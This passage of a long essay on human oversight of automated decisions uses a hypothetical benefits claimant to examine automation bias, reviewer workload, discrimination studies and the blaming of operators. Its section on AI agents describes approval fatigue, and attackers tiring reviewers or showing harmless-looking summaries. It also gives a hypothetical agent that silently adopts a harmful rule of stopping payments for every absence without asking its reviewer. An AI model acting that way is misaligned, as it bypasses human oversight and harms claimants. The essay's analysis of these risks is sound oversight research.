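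An agency needs both the reviewer and the analyst. The reviewer can step in this month, before Ruth loses her money, but he may see only one case like hers in a year and never suspect a pattern. The analyst can protect the next thousand claimants but will not hear of Ruth until her money has gone. Reviewers also need a way to tell the analyst what they keep seeing.

Separating the layers may also reduce the conflict that Sterz and colleagues describe. A caseworker with a target for closed cases belongs to the task layer, and someone without that target can check the caseworker's decisions. In practice, the line between the layers is unclear. Gaube and colleagues place a radiologist who reviews the software's findings in the task layer, but elsewhere they cite a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report as an example of real-time oversight.

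One way to judge human oversight is by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Oversight can aim for this at three levels. At the least demanding, people take over when the software fails or reaches its limits. At the next, they detect faulty outputs and decide whether to override them. At the most demanding, they reject bad outputs and accept good ones accurately enough that they and the software together do better than either would alone. Only this level accounts for the risks reviewers add by overriding correct decisions.

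According to Crick, the legal scholar Johann Laux argues in a 2024 article on "institutionalised distrust" that the institution around a reviewer determines whether oversight is substantive or ceremonial, through its competence, information, incentives and capacity. An agency that applied this idea would plan for the possibility that its reviewers are tired, badly trained or too eager to please. For example, it might have a second person reread some of each reviewer's cases and report to someone outside the team that has to close them.

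According to Crootof and colleagues, American railway regulators already base their rules for certain train-control systems on the assumption that operators have imperfect memories and can take in only limited information at a time. Designers must keep operators actively involved so that they don't lose track of what the train is doing, and must give them prompt feedback on what the system has done and why. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with what people actually do. Under a similar rule, a benefits agency might have to state in writing that it expects a reviewer to understand a disabled woman's circumstances in two minutes. Such detailed rules are expensive, and regulators have mostly imposed them where failures can kill people.

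The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026) that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. According to Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, the committee's position is that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer must also have real permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in the time available.

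A reviewer's independence from the software depends partly on when he sees its score. If Ruth's reviewer sees a high score first, he may then notice mostly what confirms it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers could make up their own minds before the system shows them its output. They also mention evidence that making people think about a case for a while first partly counters the effect of the score, though people like the system less. Reading the file first doesn't make a reviewer independent of his manager, and he may still approve the stoppage if his contract comes up for renewal in June and his manager dislikes delays.

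The committee also objected that technology companies can pass liability on to deployers who are worse placed to prevent harm, and argued that responsibility should rest with whoever can best prevent it. By the same reasoning, Ruth's agency should not pass responsibility on to a reviewer. The government had two months to reply and made no commitments by the deadline, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

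### How many reviewers?

Whether a reviewer has enough time is partly a question of arithmetic. Suppose the program at Ruth's agency proposes 240 stoppages a day and one person reviews them. An eight-hour day has 480 minutes, so each case gets two. If it takes 12 minutes to read a file, one reviewer can handle 40 cases, and the office needs six:

reviewers needed = cases per day × minutes per case ÷ minutes each reviewer works

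240 × 12 ÷ 480 = 6

With only one reviewer, the agency must either leave 200 cases waiting or have him sign them unread. Better training or a clearer screen might cut the reading time to ten minutes, but training can't cut it to two if the medical report alone takes five.

Six reviewers is also an optimistic figure, because it allows no time for breaks or phone calls. Reading the file would not have told anyone that Ruth was in hospital. If one case in ten needs a 20-minute call, the average rises to 14 minutes and the office needs seven reviewers. If breaks and meetings also take up an hour of each person's day, it needs eight. Proper review may therefore use up much of what an agency hoped to save on staff by buying the program.

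The agency might instead have software pick out the 40 cases that most need attention. Sterz and colleagues say such preselection can help, since it leaves reviewers more time for each case. But if the tool flags only cases with scores close to the threshold, and Ruth's score was far above it, no person will look at her file. Under the British regulator's draft guidance, the 200 unselected cases would count as having had no human involvement.

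Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, put people in a similar position. They gave four groups of three, all with a background in psychology or computer science, two test exercises that an AI system had marked. Each exercise had 41 answers, and participants had 20 minutes to check the marks for both, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline answers or on the system's known weaknesses. They also wanted clear responsibilities, more insight into how the system worked, to feel that they were contributing, and colleagues to talk to.

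Faas and colleagues studied how reviewing felt to twelve people in a workshop, so their findings can't show how accurate reviewers are. But how the work feels affects whether people keep doing it properly. A shortage of time is at first a problem of knowledge, because the reviewer can't read the file, but it may become a problem of intentions once he decides that reading files is pointless.

### Testing whether oversight works

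*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether a deployer has met its duties. One is for an auditor to go through a checklist, asking whether there is a stop button, whether the reviewer has had adequate training, and whether anyone has told him that people tend to trust machines too much. This is cheap and quick, but Ruth's agency could tick every box and still give its reviewer only two minutes per case. Adding items would help only up to a point, because the list has no obvious end.

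The alternative is to watch reviewers for a set period and measure whether they notice faulty outputs and override them correctly. This gives direct evidence, but it takes money and people who know how to run such studies. Results from a hospital may not apply to a benefits office, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test after the software or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist leaves doubt.

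Ruth's agency could test its reviewer by slipping 50 invented files into his queue, 25 with a proper reason for stopping payments and 25 without. The testers would need to record both how many wrong stoppages he rejects and how many right ones he approves, because a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score on the first measure alone. The test has limits because reviewers may recognise the invented files, and testers can only include mistakes they have thought of, which at this agency did not include hospital stays.

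Some cases have no agreed right answer to test against. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a deployer could always argue afterwards that its own was the best possible.

The override rate, which the software records automatically, can't show on its own whether human oversight is meaningful. A low rate might mean that the software is good or that the reviewers are idle. For example, three offices that each reject 20 of 1,000 proposed stoppages have the same 2% override rate, but possibly for different reasons.

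| Office | Wrong proposals | Wrong proposals rejected | Right proposals rejected | Claimants who wrongly lose money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful reviewers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor software, hurried reviewers | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Poor software, reviewers who reject cases at random | 200 | 4 | 16 | 196 |

All three have an override rate of 2%. To tell them apart, someone has to find out which proposals were wrong, for example by thoroughly investigating a random sample of stoppages and phoning the claimants. Successful appeals provide some evidence, but they miss everyone who was too ill or discouraged to appeal. A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because the software may be bad or the reviewers may be overconfident. Sterz and colleagues also mention that people in badly designed jobs may override outputs just to feel needed.

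Deployers' reports about their own oversight are even weaker evidence. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, cites a government survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they checked the outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. But Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that when the ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment, it concluded that many who automate hiring were probably relying on solely automated decisions, often without realising it. The two findings do not contradict each other, because the survey covered many uses of AI besides hiring, but they are a good reason to look at what reviewers do before accepting that they check.

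### Accuracy and moral distance

A reviewer could pass all these tests and still be morally distant from Ruth. He might reject every wrong stoppage because he enjoys finding mistakes, without thinking about what the money is for.

Causal power and self-control determine whether the reviewer can act on his understanding of Ruth's situation and his concern about it, but they do not increase either. A sympathetic reviewer whose button is broken is morally close to Ruth but cannot help her.

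Knowledge can make the reviewer more accurate, help him understand Ruth's situation, or both. Knowing how often the program makes mistakes helps only with accuracy, while knowing that she was in hospital helps with both. Learning that her rent is due on the first of the month and that she has no savings may not make him more accurate, since it may not affect whether she qualifies for the benefit. But a morally distant official fails to grasp this kind of fact, and knowing it might persuade the reviewer to phone today instead of next week.

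Professional pride and concern for claimants can both make a reviewer careful, and both could count as fitting intentions. The difference may show when the rules allow a harsh decision that nobody would call a mistake. Pride gives a reviewer no reason to hesitate, but a reviewer who is concerned for the claimant might at least delay stopping payments until the claimant has had a chance to explain.

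Tracing can bring managers and designers closer to claimants if answering for the system requires them to find out what it does to people. Tracking doesn't necessarily bring anyone closer, because a program can spare hospital patients without any employee knowing they exist. Extra reviewers give an agency more time, which it can use to read records twice or to talk to claimants.

Testing reviewers with invented files that contain planted errors measures only their accuracy. To learn about moral distance, the agency could ask reviewers what usually happens to a claimant in the month after a stoppage and compare their answers with what claimants say.

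## Can reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Reviewers catch some of a system's mistakes, but usually fewer than lawmakers expect, and they also reject some correct outputs. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how good the system is and what information the reviewer has that the system lacks.

### How automation bias arises

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. Reviewers make an error of commission when they follow bad advice, as Ruth Calder's reviewer would if he approved the stoppage despite the diagnosis in her file. They make an error of omission when they fail to act because the system gave no warning. If the program at Ruth's agency checks only whether claimants still qualify, the reviewer may never notice one the agency underpays.

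Reviewers miss some mistakes because of anchoring. If they see the score before the file, they tend to start from the score and adjust too little. Their attention also fades when errors are rare and nearly every case is routine. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites studies in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more heavily on a system's advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they thought well of AI.

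Loss of skill takes longer. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, yet they have to take over when it can't handle a case. A caseworker who assessed claims for ten years before the software arrived may sense that something is odd about Ruth's. Someone hired afterwards, who has only ever approved scores, may not know what an ordinary claim looks like. Green adds that checking a prediction can be harder than making one, since agencies usually buy a system because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes.

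People can also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which means disregarding a system after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than they are. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have found automation bias mainly in diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, such as a fault in an engine, and algorithm aversion mainly in forecasts of what people will do, such as which students will succeed. Ruth's case is closer to a diagnosis, because there is already a fact about whether she still qualifies.

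### Green's two criticisms

Green's first criticism of the 41 policies he collected is that people cannot do what the policies assume. When police officers in London checked matches from a live facial recognition system, they judged the matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often make the opposite mistake, overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial, which puts more people in jail. Their discretion was supposed to guard against biased software, but they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

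His evidence suggests that policies that require "meaningful" oversight do little better. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust the algorithm more, even when it is wrong or the explanation has nothing to do with how it works. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. In simulated sentencing and bail decisions, judges, law students and members of the public who saw a risk score also gave risk more weight relative to other factors, apparently without noticing.

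The second criticism is that the policies give false assurance. Because a person will check the results, an agency feels able to adopt a system that it would otherwise have to improve or abandon. Green's main example is the Wisconsin ruling that let judges consult risk scores. The court worried about errors in the COMPAS risk score but upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. Green replies that if a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to show it to the judge, and if it may, the court's worries still apply.

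Relying on a reviewer also lets an agency both praise and excuse its software. The Austrian employment service promoted an algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion" for staff to review. Green thinks this would let managers and suppliers escape responsibility even if reviewers were reliable, so his second criticism does not depend entirely on his first.

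The first claim is about evidence, and Green made it in 2022. He left open how far better design could improve oversight. Researchers have since run larger and more careful tests.

### Doctors and a failing system

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied what happens when an accurate AI system starts to fail. Forty-eight people with medical training each classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in testing, but had actually set the recommendations themselves, so that nine of the first ten were right, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the sound wave shown on screen also came from a different recording, which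 gave participants another sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. In the first block, the AI alone would have scored 90%, so the people made the results worse. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, they rejected 58% and followed the rest. For half of the participants, the researchers also measured accuracy before each recommendation was shown. This unaided accuracy did not fall as the system failed, and from the second block onwards it was higher than participants' accuracy with the AI's help.

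These participants had to answer before the recommendation appeared, and could then change their answer. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is meant to prevent anchoring. It brought no overall improvement. In the last block, participants who answered first scored 52%, while those who saw the recommendation first scored 65%. Some of those who answered first must have given up a correct answer for a wrong one. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who believed the system was 96% accurate took disagreement as a sign that they were mistaken. Their confidence in their first answers dropped sooner than their trust in the AI, although those answers were as good as before.

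Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

The paper calls all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors still under supervision, and 11 were experienced. Experience did not affect the results, though a group of 11 is too small to settle that. Participants had no patient to examine or medical history to read. Real systems also rarely go from 90% to zero within 40 cases, but people would probably notice a collapse like this more easily than a slow decline.

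Other evidence on forming a view first is more favourable. Green cites earlier experiments in which it improved joint decisions. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a way of doing social science with AI in which a researcher must approve certain steps before any results are visible, and reports fewer failures. The study did not observe how researchers decided at these checkpoints. But its design has the advantage that the early decision was binding, whereas participants in Schlicker's heart-sound experiment could drop their first answer as soon as the machine disagreed. At Ruth's agency, asking the reviewer for his own view first might therefore work better if any disagreement with the program automatically sent the case to a second person.

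### Do overseers stop discrimination?

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first recruited 528 Italians and Germans as "applicants". In one task, the applicants added up numbers for five minutes. In another, they received money to invest and chose how much to return to the lender. The researchers then asked 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking to choose between applicants in 12 pairs, and paid each professional according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

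About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI system, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" system, which used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

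Participants followed the fair and generic systems equally often. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the generic one. The fair system did not remove bias over nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that their participants showed algorithm aversion, because they often ignored the advice of both the fair and the biased system. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Participants still discriminated as the biased advice suggested, because they resisted the biased system no more than the fair one. If an employer's whole staff gives in slightly to the same bias, that can change who gets hired.

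The discriminatory system was also somewhat better at predicting performance on the researchers' data, so participants who wanted to earn money had a reason to follow it. This makes the experiment a less clean test of whether people can spot bias, but closer to real working conditions. The 13 professionals interviewed afterwards put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system. The EU Policy Lab's summary of the research, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends such guidance, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and giving decision-makers data about their own performance and possible biases.

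A University of Washington experiment had a similar result. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, sometimes with suggestions from a simulated AI system that favoured one race. Their choices mirrored the system's bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

### Are people and AI better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known summary of earlier research. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

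The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the two together beat the people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One group of researchers ran the same experiment with different tasks. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People scored 81% at identifying birds, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. Explanations and confidence levels from the AI made no significant difference.

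These experiments used systems much weaker than those of 2026. If people help most where they outperform the software, they should help on fewer tasks as the software improves. But every experiment compared people and AI on a measure the researchers had chosen in advance. A program could predict who will fail a reassessment better than Ruth's reviewer and still have no way to get Ruth's explanation for missing hers.

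In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind these results and found that most gave people little chance to learn. A typical experiment had one session of 30 cases, no practice, and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included such feedback. When people received both explanations and feedback, the human–AI combination tended to outperform the better of the two working alone, by about 0.30. When they received explanations without feedback, it did worse, by 0.31. Berger and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps mainly when people can find out whether to believe it.

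The comparison is between different studies, only 24 results had both features, and the uncertainty range for the estimated gain includes zero. No study in the collection varied only the feedback. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine also report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

Reviewers in a benefits office get little feedback. Ruth's reviewer clicks "approve" and never hears of her again. If she appeals and wins, somebody in another building learns that stopping her benefits was a mistake. The agency could send him the result, but it would arrive months later.

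### When a reviewer adds errors

A conscientious reviewer can make a good system worse. In a hypothetical example, a program decides 10,000 cases and gets 500 of them wrong. A reviewer overrides 30% of the wrong outputs and 4% of the right ones. That is 150 wrong outputs and 380 right ones, so the review adds more errors than it removes.

- The reviewer fixes 30% of 500 errors, which is 150.
- The reviewer spoils 4% of 9,500 correct outputs, which is 380.
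- The number of errors left is 500 − 150 + 380 = 730.

The reviewer is over seven times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one, so he can tell them apart to some extent. He still adds 230 errors because there are 19 times as many right outputs that he can wrongly override.

In general, let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and *f* the share of right outputs that he overrides. He improves the results only if he fixes more than he spoils:

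*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

which is the same as

*h* ÷ *f* > (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*

If 5% of outputs are wrong, the right-hand side is 19. To break even, a reviewer who overrides 4% of right outputs would have to catch 76% of the wrong ones, and one who catches 30% of the wrong ones could override only about 1.6% of the right ones. Solving for *e* gives the break-even error rate, *f* ÷ (*h* + *f*). For a reviewer who catches 30% and overrides 4%, that is about 11.8%. If the program is wrong less often than that, his review adds more errors than it removes.

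| Wrong outputs in 10,000 | Errors fixed | Errors created | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 600 | 320 | 1,720 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 360 | 1,060 |
| 500 | 150 | 380 | 730 |
| 100 | 30 | 396 | 466 |

A reviewer whose behaviour stays the same does more damage as the software improves. In practice he would probably override less, since people who rarely see a mistake tend to do so. That would spoil fewer right outputs but also catch fewer wrong ones. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, people lowered the system's accuracy from 90% to 81%. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors often dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their own first impressions. Some critics conclude that where AI is consistently better, a human check only adds noise.

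This conclusion assumes that all errors are equally bad. Suppose the 10,000 outputs are all proposals to stop someone's benefit. The reviewer then saves 150 people from wrongly losing their income and lets 380 others keep payments they are no longer entitled to. The reviewer is worth having if a wrongful stoppage does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a wrongful payment (380 ÷ 150), and many people would say that taking a disabled woman's rent money does far more harm than that. The calculation also assumes that an override is final. If the reviewer instead continues the payment for a fortnight and writes to the claimant, a mistaken override costs the agency two weeks' benefit and the postage.

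### When staff caught the errors

The best contrary evidence comes from Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, whose staff decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016, the county began giving them a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk to the children in each case. A technical fault made the program calculate some scores from wrong data, which allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to compare, in nearly 12,000 cases, the score that workers saw with the one they should have seen.

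After the tool arrived, the staff investigated more of the high-scoring cases and fewer of the low-scoring ones, but they did not follow it blindly. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases in which the true score was higher, and only about 30% of the others. Social workers then visited the families under investigation. They opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been underestimated, and for 15% of the others, which suggests that the staff were right to worry about the underestimated cases.

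Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The program marked the cases it scored as riskiest for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline one. They declined to investigate 34% of these cases overall, and 43% of those marked only because of the fault. The difference is in the right direction but not large. Many of the wrong scores were also only slightly wrong.

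De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the staff did so well, but they suggest several reasons. The staff heard the calls themselves and could open the county's records, which often still contained the correct information when the program's copy did not. They had learned to make these decisions before the score existed, and they were free to disagree with it. The lack of an explanation from the program may also have helped, because a neat summary of the data might have discouraged them from looking at the records.

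The doctors in the heart-sound trial had only the recording, which was also all the AI was supposed to have. The hotline staff had a caller's voice and a second set of records. Ruth's reviewer is more like the doctors. He has the same attendance record and medical report as the program and lacks the same fact, so his agreement adds little.

The Allegheny staff also had experience from before the tool was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start work with the score already on their screens would do as well. Their study ends in December 2017, so it can't be used to test this.

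### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, choosing which files to open and which programs to run. The usual safeguard is to have the agent ask a person for permission before certain actions. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that overseeing an agent this way is harder than checking a single score. The person, who often also wants the task finished, has to follow a changing plan, remember what the agent has done and predict what each action will lead to, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it.

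Suppose Ruth's agency tells an agent to clear its backlog of missed reassessments. The agent asks the reviewer whether it may open the attendance records, copy them to a table, look up addresses and draft some letters. He approves each request because each is harmless, and then approves an update to the payments file as well. But while planning between two of these requests, the agent decided to treat every absence as grounds for stopping payments. That was the important choice, and the agent never asked him about it.

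Mistakes and false alarms also add up when a task has many steps. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a task has 20 steps and that 1% of steps are wrong. The chance of at least one mistake is about 18%. A reviewer who catches 30% of wrong steps lowers the chance of an uncaught mistake to about 13%. But if he also objects to 4% of the right steps, he will needlessly interrupt more than half of all tasks, and most people in that position would soon stop objecting.

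Companies that make agents call this approval fatigue. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's engineers write in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that people eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accept 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most requests are probably safe, so a high rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. Anthropic therefore measured how often people stopped dangerous commands. Hyrax reports that testers caught 143 of 1,053, or about 14%. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and unsafe, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline during a session.

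In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for most of its plans, so users no longer approve each action. Replacing the person seems to have made the agent safer for the one purpose of stopping recognisably dangerous commands. A classifier like this would not obviously help Ruth, because updating a payments file is what a benefits agent is supposed to do.

People seem to be more critical when they review a whole plan. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with about 3% of single requests. Some of those rejections may reflect taste, but a plan does contain the important choices. A reviewer who saw "stop payments for everyone who missed a reassessment" might ask about people in hospital. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records a similar proposal from Microsoft, which told a US government consultation that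 agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. This depends on the agent recognising which actions those are. The same document warns that attackers might tire reviewers out with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

Experienced users take shortcuts as well. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Besides approving requests, the developers restricted what an agent could do before it started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. But they found the agent's code hard to review, and some treated it as correct if it passed its automated tests. The researchers describe the developers' aim as efficient rather than perfect oversight. These developers were heavy users who understood the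 technology, and the researchers expect others to find oversight harder.

Mitchell and her co-authors warn that, in the long term, "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who mostly approve an agent's work get less practice at doing it themselves, and so become worse at judging it. They add that developers may then train later versions on users' approvals. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries. This feedback loop is a prediction, and the paper presents no experiment showing it. Some of the paper's evidence for lost skill is also preliminary, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI.

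The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. It also argues that better logs and explanations probably won't be enough, because tired people don't read them.

Several of their remedies do not rely on the reviewer staying alert. A deployer can plant known errors among the requests and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training. It can also limit the length of shifts, move staff between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. At Ruth's agency, each reviewer might spend one day a week assessing claims from scratch, which would preserve skill but take up a fifth of the time available for review. The agency could also record how long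 reviewers take and how often they disagree with the program. Mitchell and her co-authors warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the records to judge staff. A reviewer who knows that the agency counts his disagreements might start to disagree as often as he thinks it wants him to.

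## Can a person in the loop make moral distance worse?

A reviewer who catches only a few of a program's mistakes can still do damage if his presence gives everyone else a reason to stop thinking about the person affected.

Suppose Ruth Calder's agency starts with no reviewers. The manager is uneasy about software that stops payments by itself, so she phones twenty claimants a week to ask what happened to them. The agency then hires a reviewer, who signs each stoppage in ninety seconds. The manager stops phoning because she assumes he checks the cases, but he doesn't check them because he assumes the program is usually right. Nobody at the agency now asks claimants what happened to them. When Ruth complains, the manager says that a trained official approved the decision, and the official says that Ruth's score was high.

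This happens only if somebody was paying attention before. If the manager never phoned anyone, the reviewer takes nothing away from Ruth and may occasionally help her.

A nominal reviewer can also waste Ruth's time. A loan applicant can ask a human adviser for reasons and, if those are poor, complain to the adviser's supervisor or a regulator (Blog of the APA, American Philosophical Association, 2023). A computer may give no reasons at all. Ruth can write to a named person, but he can only repeat the score, and she may spend weeks arguing with him before she reaches anyone who can change the program.

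### The moral buffer

The term "moral buffer" comes from Mary Cummings, an engineer then at MIT who studied how people work with automated systems. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), she argued that a computer interface can let people distance themselves morally from what they do with it. She distinguished the buffer from Bandura's moral disengagement. The buffer is a thing or procedure, such as a screen or an automated recommendation, that makes disengagement easier.

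Cummings's main example was remote weapons. The US military was developing missiles that an operator could redirect to a new target within minutes, and it had recently fired missiles in Iraq from over a thousand miles away. Older missiles had needed months of planning, and nobody could redirect them after launch. Cummings worried that commanders would choose new targets with less thought, particularly if the software felt like a game, as it might with one military planning tool that offered help through a cheerful cartoon dog.

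Her other example, APACHE, is closer to Ruth's case. This hospital tool estimates when further treatment would be futile. It predicts better for groups than for individuals, and its designers meant doctors to consult it before deciding whether to withdraw life support. But if its advice keeps proving accurate, overworked staff may start to follow it by default. A doctor could then say that the computer had made the decision, even though APACHE cannot turn off a ventilator and a doctor is in the loop throughout.

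Cummings presented the moral buffer as a possibility and did not measure it. She cited interviews in which 29 male computer science students held computers at least partly responsible for errors, which is weak evidence about doctors or commanders. Much of her other support, from Milgram and from Grossman's work on killing, concerns distance from the victim more than the effect of a recommendation.

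A procedure can also be a buffer, so the review may let the manager feel that she did not really stop the payments, just as the score does for Ruth's reviewer.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame, but this protects the technology rather than the person.

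Her first example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A valve then opened to release pressure and jammed open, so cooling water drained out. Backup water could not get in because someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor core, so they inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

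Within two weeks of the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and had kept the reactor running, and they had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves. The President's commission found problems throughout the system, yet wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

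Her second example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. Its angle became so steep that the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly began to lower the nose, the warning started again. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that the sensors could freeze and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

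Elish argues that aviation rules encourage this kind of blame. The authorities count an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be at fault. A benefits agency could likewise count its program as safe because a reviewer can reject each proposal, which would make every wrongful stoppage the reviewer's mistake.

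Some operators escape blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses after technicians typed commands too quickly. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians had no way to see the fault, and that the story broke almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer. She expects operators to become crumple zones mainly in the first days after a highly publicised accident. Most wrongful benefit stoppages unfold slowly and get little publicity, so Ruth's reviewer may be less likely than a pilot to be blamed publicly, unless a newspaper identifies her.

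Elish writes about how the public and the press assign blame, mainly in America, and leaves legal liability aside. Cummings writes about how responsible a person feels. A person can be blamed without feeling responsible, or the reverse, and either might happen to Ruth's reviewer.

| | Others blame him | Others do not blame him |
|---|---|---|
| **He feels responsible** | He suspected that Ruth was ill but could not open her file, and a newspaper prints his name | He loses sleep over her case while the press blames "the computer" |
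| **He does not feel responsible** | He forgets the case by lunchtime, and the agency later dismisses him over it | He forgets the case, and nobody ever asks who approved it |

A moral buffer causes harm before the decision, when a reviewer who felt responsible might have phoned Ruth. A crumple zone causes harm mostly after the decision. It is unfair to the reviewer, and it may also hurt the next claimant, because an agency that has blamed and dismissed the reviewer has less reason to change its program.

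### One action or six

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how far a person's choices affect their sense of responsibility. They recruited 274 people online to watch ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each video, the drone got into trouble, for example because of bad weather or a broken camera. Six possible actions appeared on the screen, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

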